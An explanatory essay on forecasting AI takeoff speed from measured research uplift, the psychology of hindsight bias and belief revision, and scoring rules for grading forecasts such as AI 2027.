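This stability depends partly on the eightfold figure, and the result still varies with β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 if β is 30% and 4.3 if it is 70%. AI also tends to write longer code. Developers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa's central figure is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

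### What a fourfold speed-up would mean

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about how large a labor speed-up it would take to double the pace of overall progress. Greenblatt thinks it would take a speed-up of about 5.3 times, while Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff had reported, or about 40-fold. For a fourfold gain, Greenblatt estimates that overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast, and Anthropic said only that the multiplier would be "below 2×".

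Anthropic hasn't published its formula. In Greenblatt's formula, a 40-fold speed-up would double the pace of progress only if the exponent on labor were about 0.25 instead of 0.55. The table compares the overall pace of progress under the two exponents.

| Staff work faster by | Exponent 0.55 (Greenblatt) | Exponent 0.25 (implied by Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
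| 30× | 4.7× | 1.9× |

A lower exponent means that experiments are a tighter bottleneck. Anthropic may also have allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which Greenblatt's formula omits. Or it may have thought, as Greenblatt did, that its staff's "fourfold" meant much less than a fourfold speed-up of everything they do. He guessed that the labor speed-up at Anthropic was 1.55, so he and the company probably had similar views of how much AI was speeding up progress in April. They disagreed about how much more uplift it would take to double the pace.

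The exponent matters much more for takeoff than for current progress. If AI made research labor 30 times as productive and the gain then stayed at that level, progress that would have taken five years at the old pace would take 13 months with an exponent of 0.55, or 32 months with an exponent of 0.25. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

He also said that a confirmed fourfold speed-up would have radically shortened his timelines, moving his median for the automated coder from 4 years away to about 1.3 and his median for AI that matches human AI researchers from 5 years away to about 2.5. But the gap between the medians would have stayed at about a year, because he would mainly have concluded that AI was further along than he had thought. High uplift today can therefore strongly suggest that takeoff will come early without telling us much about how fast it will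 be.

### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project began using uplift to forecast the automated coder. Its older method extrapolated METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. Coding uplift has a clearer finishing point, which Kokotajlo put at about 20 in the simplest version of the new method. That version assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. The time left is

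doubling time × log₂[(20 − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months. The table shows how that result changes with the uplift and the doubling time.

| Current coding uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 months | 26 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
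| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

The doubling time came partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, this means the part of the uplift above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time to allow for Mythos Preview's above-trend score and for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. If staff always exaggerate the part above 1 by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But that factor may have changed, because Anthropic changed how it surveyed its staff, and METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents.

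A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that even a huge speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. The group replied that it expects AI to take over more and more of the work until it can do all of it. The objection applies more strongly to takeoff speed than to timelines, because the last few tasks that still need people could hold up everything else.

The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch's index. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, adoption and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. One reader trusted this method least, because adoption and financing could keep revenue rising even if capability stopped improving.

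All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, so the group's timelines moved only slightly earlier while its confidence rose. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the settings for each method and already had a date in mind. The model now also includes the time needed to retrain AI before it can benefit from a new research idea, which lowered its estimated probability of a very fast takeoff.

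### Evidence from the autumn of 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, drew on much better access than any earlier estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

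*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Greenblatt's formula can convert METR's figures into a labor speed-up. If AI supplies 80% of the added speed, as METR guessed, an overall pace of 1.9 means that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. With an exponent of 0.55, that requires staff to work 3.8 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.25, it requires them to work about 19 times as fast, which is far more than the average gain Anthropic's staff reported in April. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which covers all developers, requires a speed-up of about 2 times with the higher exponent and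 5 times with the lower. METR's main estimate therefore favors the higher exponent, which implies a faster takeoff, while its lower estimate is consistent with either exponent. The comparison is rough because the 80% is a guess and outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's own estimate had risen too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version of that report, the central estimate of the speedup was just under 2, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

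The model releases themselves added less evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it judged the acceleration of its internal research to be in line with current trends. After the November release, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, sharply disputed the company's treatment of risks from automated research.

### Which findings would separate fast from slow takeoff

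Much of the uplift evidence that companies publish would be common before either a fast or a slow takeoff. Even before a slow takeoff, AI could write nearly all the code and staff could feel several times faster, because experiments could remain the bottleneck. The most informative findings are about how AI affects that bottleneck.

| Finding at a release | Before a slow takeoff | Before a fast takeoff |
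|---|---|---|
| Record score, cause unknown | Expected | Expected |
| AI writes nearly all the code | Expected | Expected |
| Staff report a fourfold speed-up | Expected | Expected |
| Large labor speed-up, but little faster progress | Expected | Unlikely |
| Much faster progress with the same computing power for experiments | Unlikely | Expected |
| AI chooses experiments better than the best researchers, before coding is fully automated | Unlikely | More likely |

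Some observations can be much stronger evidence of a fast takeoff than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff poll reporting a fourfold gain from AI has a 90% chance of appearing before a fast takeoff and an 80% chance before a slow one. Seeing that poll would raise a 25% belief in a fast takeoff to 27%. Suppose also that an AI able to choose experiments better than the best researchers has a 40% chance of appearing this early before a fast takeoff and a 10% chance before a slow one. Seeing such an AI would raise the same 25% belief to 57%.

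Forecasters can also write down in advance how much AI would need to speed up research by each date on a fast path. Greenblatt did this late in 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, for a path on which AI fully automates research engineering by December 2026 and matches Nobel Prize winners across most fields about three months later. He estimated that research engineers on this path would be 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. He thought AI this capable had only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

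The spring figure was close to what happened. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.75. By August, Kokotajlo's estimate for coding was still only 2, which is good evidence against that particular path. The 3.8 implied by METR's main estimate in November is much closer to the path, but still below the September level.

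## Hindsight bias and other errors in revising beliefs

Greenblatt could compare measured uplift with the path he had expected because he had written that path down. Most people who react to a release have only a memory of what they expected, and knowing the result distorts that memory. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. It makes surprises seem smaller, so people learn less from them than they should.

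### Judging probabilities after the outcome

In the classic experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence saying how the event ended. Each of these groups read a different ending, so three of the four were false.

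In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome occurred judged it more likely than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group, students who read that the British had beaten the Gurkhas put the chance of a British victory at 57%, while those who didn't know the outcome put it at 34%. The outcome they read also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it very important that the officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought this fairly irrelevant.

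A higher probability after the event isn't necessarily a mistake, because a British victory is some evidence about how such campaigns tend to go, just as a high score is evidence about the trend in AI. Fischhoff's other two experiments addressed this problem by asking students to estimate judgments made without knowledge of the outcome. When 80 students answered as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't known the outcome, and the effect was 8.7 points.

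### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's visits

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

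About two-thirds of the students misremembered their forecasts mostly in the direction of the outcome. For events they believed had happened, 67% showed this bias when recalling their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% did after three to six months. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with 57% remembering lower probabilities than they had given.

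For events that students believed had happened, a line through the median answers gives a remembered forecast of 54 + 0.37x for an original forecast of x%, so students remembered a 20% forecast as about 61%. The line is unreliable for low forecasts because few unlikely events happened, and ordinary forgetting also pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. Still, students forgot that most of the surprising events had seemed unlikely to them. Of the events they had originally given a 5% chance, they believed 16% had happened, but they remembered giving less than 30% to very few events that happened.

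### How large the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had reported a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies and called the effect small. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses mostly agree about the size but describe it differently.

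FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12.

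Researchers also asked people how surprising they found the results of scientific experiments, a task closer to judging AI releases. Those who had seen the results found them less surprising than those who considered them as hypothetical. Chen and colleagues repeated this study with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real but modest on average, and it matters most for forecasts people made months ago and never wrote down.

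### Learning too little from a surprise

Suppose a forecaster who expects steady progress gives a 20% chance that the next leading model will score above some level. A colleague who expects acceleration gives 60%. The model does, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the colleague's view is 60/20, or 3. If the forecaster then misremembers their estimate as 40%, the ratio shrinks to 60/40, or 1.5.

If the forecaster previously gave the colleague a 25% chance of being right, the correct ratio raises this to 50%, but the misremembered one raises it only to 33%. After three independent surprises of the same kind, the forecaster should be at 90% but will be at only 53%. With a distortion as large as the Nixon line implies, the remembered forecast would be 61% and the forecaster would learn nothing.

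The error is smaller when the model scores below the level. The correct ratio is then 80/40, or 2, in favor of the forecaster's own view, and remembering the 20% as 10% raises it only to 2.25. But both errors favor the view the forecaster already held. Correct revisions average to zero, so the forecaster's probability for the colleague's view should still average 25% after the release. With these two false memories, it averages 19%.

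Hindsight bias can also make people too confident in their next forecast. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a study of horse-race betting in which researchers encouraged some participants to feel they had known the result all along. Those participants became more confident and more willing to make similar bets. So someone who revises their beliefs too little after one release may still be overconfident in predicting the next.

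### Why other people's misses look foolish

The students in Fischhoff's third experiment thought that others would have seen the outcome coming, and people tend to judge forecasters the same way. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but when one does, a critic who now thinks any sensible person would have said 50% will think the forecaster was careless. Fischhoff called it "unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for such errors without improving the fallible systems they work in.

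The forecaster may make the opposite mistake. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel responsible for a bad result tend to claim that nobody could have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to claim that it was obvious. The forecaster and the critic can therefore both misjudge how predictable a surprising release was.

Mowshowitz complains that many people should have made much of their November revision months earlier. He may be right, but this is hard to assess because hindsight bias would make the earlier evidence look stronger than it was. In the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had both scored below Epoch's trend line, so someone following only public scores had reason to wait. Someone following research uplift had a better reason to revise, although METR had not yet published its estimate for Anthropic. A fair assessment would compare each person's beliefs with what that person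 could have known at the time.

### What reduces hindsight bias

Roese and Vohs recommend considering the opposite, which means explaining how an outcome that didn't happen could have happened. In one study they describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some. In related experiments on predictions, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible alternative, not just the exact opposite, could help.

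To reduce hindsight bias after a model scores well above trend, a forecaster might explain how the company could instead have had a failed training run or released a smaller model. Two or three explanations are enough. People who struggle to think of ten tend to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible, which can make the bias worse.

The 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. That average combines different methods, and simply warning people does little, so it doesn't refute the better results for considering the opposite. But it is a good reason not to rely on mental exercises alone. Expertise isn't a dependable defense either, since a smaller meta-analysis in 1991 linked it to less bias but the 2004 one found no relationship.

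Writing a forecast down removes the need to remember it. People can still convince themselves that the result was inevitable, but they can no longer believe they gave it a 40% chance if they wrote down 20%.

### Whether people revise too much or too little

Hindsight bias makes people learn too little from surprises, but other errors can make their beliefs swing too much. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give too little weight to their earlier beliefs, so the latest evidence mostly determines what they believe. Suppose someone gives acceleration an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and then sees a score that is 1.5 times as likely with acceleration as without it. The odds should rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If the person gives the earlier belief only half its proper weight, the old odds count as 2 to 1 (the square root of 4), and the new odds are 3 to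 1, or 75%, so the person becomes less confident when they should have become more confident.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for excessive movement in beliefs that doesn't require knowing how strong each piece of evidence was. If a person updates correctly, the squares of their revisions add up, on average, to the fall in their uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability they assign.

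The probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero, and the squared revision is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then moves to either zero or 100%, and the squared revisions add up to 0.3125. The average of the two cases is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, while prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much. In laboratory studies, people have more often revised their beliefs too little, but they were usually given fairly strong evidence, and much daily news is weak evidence. If the strength of the evidence explains the difference, people could overreact to an ordinary model release and underreact to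 strong evidence such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The test has been of little use for judging AI forecasters so far because most of them publish median dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that no sequence of expected values is enough by itself to show irrationality, since large swings are reasonable if the range of possible values is wide enough. The same is true of medians, so a forecaster whose median moves from 2027 to 2031 and back may have a very wide distribution. Applying the test would require forecasters to keep publishing the probability that the same event will happen by the same date.

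Even then, one person's record would rarely be enough. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest a cutoff of about 1.3 for rejecting correct updating at the 5% level, which would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points to reach. No single record of small revisions can show that someone moved too little, because the decisive evidence may not have arrived yet. The test therefore can't show that Greenblatt's two modest revisions after GPT-5 were too large or too small.

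For groups, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, equivalent to 300 revisions of ten percentage points each. Fifty AI forecasters could reach that with six such revisions each. But if they were all reacting to the same releases, their revisions would be far from independent and would provide weaker evidence than 300 independent ones.

Forecasting tournaments provide a more direct test because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their first forecast or make large, infrequent revisions.

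Making smaller revisions would not necessarily make a poor forecaster better. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised in small steps did better because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. People who made frequent revisions, however, improved over time. There is some evidence that these habits can be taught. Scientific American reports that the researchers gave an hour of training to about half of the participants, chosen at random, who then made smaller, more frequent revisions and more accurate forecasts.

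These findings support small revisions after ordinary AI releases, especially since a first above-trend score is usually weak evidence about takeoff. They don't support a fixed limit on the size of a revision, because tournament questions typically had answers within months and the news about them often arrived gradually. A forecaster who learned that AI was choosing experiments better than the best researchers would need to make a large revision at once.

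### Disputed memories of *AI 2027*

Early in 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had pushed back its predictions. *The Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several of the articles had misstated both its old and new views.

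Much of the confusion came from the year 2027, which was the most likely single year in the group's forecast but not the median. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was already 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. By January 2026 it was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look about a year longer. Some articles also treated the default output of the group's new model, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view.

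The group could correct the record because its members had stated many of their medians publicly. These showed that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2050 in early 2020 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then began moving later again in 2025. Readers who remembered only the scenario's title could easily have thought he had once been certain of 2027.

The reasons for the revisions are less well preserved. Lifland's median moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, though he suspected the cause was faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4. He had also forgotten why it moved to 2035 by the middle of 2024. Without the reasons, nobody can tell whether he gave the evidence too much weight or too little. Some of the earliest figures are also reconstructions. For example, Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he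 gave to human-level AI by 2040.

That 30% is more useful than the reconstructed median for judging his later revision, because it can be compared directly with the 40% he gave in early 2020 for the same date. The record allows few such comparisons.

### Recording the revision before a release

In a January 2026 post on the AI Futures Project site, Lifland invited people to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Written predictions prevent people from misremembering what they expected, but they can still decide afterwards what a result means. Forecasters should therefore also write down how much each possible result would change their beliefs, as Greenblatt partly did before GPT-5.

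The forecaster first chooses the measure, the version of the index and the date, so that nobody can pick a more striking result later. They then write down what each hypothesis predicts, with a margin of error, and why each could turn out to be true, which makes them consider the opposite of their own view. Next, they record how probable each range of scores is under each hypothesis and how they would revise their beliefs in response to each range.

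For example, a forecaster might use the best ECI score at the end of May 2027. That score should be about 175 if Claude Fable 5.2's score was luck and the old trend continues, about 181 if the model was a one-off jump, and about 188 if the slope has doubled. Suppose the forecaster gives these explanations probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and allows each prediction a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose they also give a fast takeoff a 40% chance if the slope has doubled and a 20% chance otherwise. Their current probability of a fast takeoff is then 26%.

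| Best score at the end of May | Chance if old trend | Chance if one-off jump | Chance if slope doubled | New probability of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 178 | 84% | 16% | Under 1% | 20% |
| 178 to 184.5 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 22% |
| Above 184.5 | Under 1% | 12% | 88% | 36% |

The forecaster can now check the plan before any result arrives. The three ranges have overall chances of about 25%, 43% and 32%. Weighted by those chances, the new probabilities average 26%, as they should.

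When the score arrives, the forecaster makes the planned revision first and records any further change separately, with the reason for it. Some further changes will be justified, for example if the company reveals that the model is much larger than anyone expected, or if Epoch rescales the index. Keeping these changes separate lets the forecaster check later whether they improved the forecast or were only a way to explain away an unwelcome result.

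The plan also makes it easier to avoid overreacting to a new record. A score of 180 in May would beat Fable 5.2's by six points and would probably produce headlines about accelerating AI. This forecaster should still lower the probability of a fast takeoff from 26% to 22%, because a doubled slope would probably have produced a higher score.

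## Scoring forecasts of AI progress and telling skill from luck

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a useful test case because it gave dates and numbers that can be compared with what happens, and its authors have graded it twice. It told one detailed story, from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The authors' median dates were later than the story's, so they expected events to unfold somewhat more slowly than it described.

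### How a pace multiplier works

A pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed that a scenario predicted. For a single prediction, one simple way to calculate it is

months the scenario took to reach a level / months the world took to reach it

In the scenario, the leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI's was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and reached $500 billion in October. The increase took six months rather than the scenario's two and a half or so, so it happened at about 0.4 times the scenario's pace.

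If no model has reached the predicted level yet, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, which is about 0.2 times the predicted pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions and concluded that progress was moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, and so were most of the qualitative predictions.

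Research uplift was far behind the forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. Its estimate of uplift at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for April 2025. A pace multiplier would therefore show almost no progress, even if uplift had been growing at the predicted rate from a lower base. The multiplier doesn't separate errors in level from errors in slope, and takeoff speed depends more on the slope.

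### How much the result depends on the grader's choices

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate, so they averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasts a year. Dividing both periods by each average pace gives the timeline it implies.

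| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 | 21 months |
| By category, highest | 66% | November 2027 | 18 months |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | 16 months |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | 14 months |

The choice of average alone moves the start of takeoff by 11 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave good reasons for their choice, since a prediction about chips is weak evidence of what AI can do with them. They also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before. Allowing for this slowdown made the takeoff run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, lengthening it to two years, a bigger change than any in the last column.

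The time-horizon prediction has a different problem, which is that its score depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 forecasting model. But the graph the group originally published contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there, or about a third slower than predicted.

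The corrected path is better for judging whether the model's assumptions were sound, but the published path is better for judging the forecaster, because it is what readers saw and because a forecaster who can choose between two paths after seeing the data has an advantage even when acting in good faith. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, so readers can decide which to use.

### The August regrading

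*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the metrics and the type of average. It used 75% as a working figure.

The rise from 65% to 75% is not good evidence that progress sped up in between. The AI Futures Project had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, among which the SWE-bench Verified prediction had been one of the least accurate. It also began grading public and internal research uplift separately. Measuring a change in pace would require grading the same predictions by the same method at both dates.

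The largest error in August was about public concern. The scenario predicted that many more people would name AI as an important problem, but the survey the group had chosen showed no increase. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. There is a case for leaving public concern out of an estimate of technical progress, because it has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, but that case would be stronger if someone had made it before the prediction failed.

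The scenario's written story had mixed results. The early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", matched events closely. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", described China's government merging the country's AI projects, which the group thought had probably not happened. The scenario also put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and an analysis based on Epoch's index put the gap at about seven months.

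Kokotajlo gave this evidence little weight. A pace of 75% implies an automated coder in mid-2027, but he moved his forecast only one month earlier in response.

### Why the pace so far says little about takeoff

In its account of events through the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly describes AI improving quickly and companies earning more from it. Many people who expect a slow takeoff would have predicted similar things. They disagree with the scenario about what happens once AI does most of the research, which it doesn't reach until 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves guessed in February that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

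Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pace multiplier at this stage averages 0.8 in worlds headed for a fast takeoff and 0.7 in other worlds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. A measured pace of 0.75 is equally likely in both, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Even a pace of 0.9 gives a ratio of only about 1.5, which raises a 25% belief in a fast takeoff to 33%.

The pace on one measure can also change quickly. In November Lifland and colleagues took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The world reached that level in 19 months instead of the scenario's 24, which is about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. Three months earlier, research uplift had been among the measures furthest behind. The new uplift figure bears more directly on takeoff than a benchmark score does, but it depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration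 came from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that even this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Building AI that outdoes every expert in every field might also require data from outside AI research, which could take years to collect however fast the research goes. This is a fair limit on the METR figures, which bear on the first part of a takeoff, from automated coding to automated research. A forecaster who expects the second part, from automated research to superintelligence, to be slow can accept the figures without expecting superintelligence soon.

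Others object that the scenario has done well only on tests that don't reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario's time horizons with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's were 111 and 114 times as long. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 111 is 27 months of progress. Much of this gap comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and messier ones, so it is weak evidence that the scenario's forecast of METR's measure was bad. It is better evidence that a forecast can be right about METR's measure and still be years early about automated research.

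### Scoring probabilities

A pace multiplier grades a single story, so it can't reward a forecaster for being appropriately unsure. A proper scoring rule can, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probabilities. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to yes, and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Lower is better. Squaring the error is what makes the rule proper. If the score were just the distance between p and o, someone who believed 70% would do best on average by saying 100%.

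The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the score is infinitely bad if q is zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes a case where the two rules differ. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records on mostly geopolitical questions). AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

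| | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.8 |

Both groups had poor Brier scores, with little difference between them. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.3, which is the natural logarithm of 3.7, the likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' view. The logarithmic score is more useful for deciding whose view to trust because it reflects this ratio. The Brier score is safer for comparing people over many questions, since one very bad forecast can't decide the result.

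The AI Futures Project did badly by the same standard in November. Even its most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that month. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast's logarithmic score is worse than 3.2. The group's forecasting model was much too slow, even though its scenario was only modestly too fast.

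### Scoring dates and whole paths

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to dates and quantities. For a date, it takes the Brier score for the question "Will it have happened by this date?" at every possible date and adds them up:

∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by date x, and H(x) is 0 before the event and 1 after it. If x is measured in years, so is the score. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 2027, 2029 and 2035, and the event comes in 2029. F is 1/3 for the two years before the event, when H is 0, and 2/3 for the six years after, when H is 1. The squared difference is 1/9 in both periods, so the score is 8 × 1/9, or about 0.89 years. A forecaster who predicted only 2028 would score 1 year, because the CRPS of a single date is its distance from the true date.

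Takeoff is about the path of AI progress over time, and scoring each date separately can miss differences between forecasts of that path. Suppose two forecasters each give even chances to the best ECI score being 190 or 200 at the end of 2027, and 205 or 215 at the end of 2028. One thinks a low score in the first year means a low score in the second, while the other thinks the two scores are unrelated. Their forecasts for each year are identical, so they will get the same CRPS.

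The energy score compares whole paths. It is

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where y is the actual path, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, E is the average and the bars mean the straight-line distance between two paths. If both years come out low, the forecaster who linked them scores 3.5 points and the other scores 4.3. If a low year leads to a high one, as it would if progress sped up, the first forecaster scores 6.5 and the second still scores 4.3. The energy score therefore penalizes someone who had ruled out acceleration, although it is not very sensitive to such differences when the forecasts are complicated.

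### Forecasts that have not resolved

Most forecasts about takeoff are still open. Statisticians call such data censored. Nobody knows when the event will happen, but the fact that it hasn't happened yet is informative. The logarithmic score handles this easily, because until the event happens, a forecaster's q is just the probability they gave that it wouldn't have happened by now.

In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Linear interpolation between their published percentiles gives about a 47% chance under Kokotajlo's forecast that it would not arrive before 2028, and about 81% under Lifland's. If it has not arrived by the start of 2028, the likelihood ratio will be 1.7 in favor of Lifland's forecast. If it arrives in September 2027, to which Kokotajlo gave about 4% and Lifland about 1.3%, the ratio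 will be about 3 in favor of Kokotajlo's. Neither result would settle who is the better forecaster.

Both forecasts assume that AI development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, the forecasts will never resolve properly, and graders should score only the years before the slowdown instead of counting later years as evidence for long timelines. This is hard to do fairly because people are more likely to impose a slowdown when takeoff seems close.

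Ignoring open forecasts biases the record. Suppose each of ten milestones is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, and a well-informed forecaster gives every one a median of five years. After two years, about two will have arrived, both before the median date. Someone who grades only those two will conclude that the forecaster expected progress to be too slow, even though the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right.

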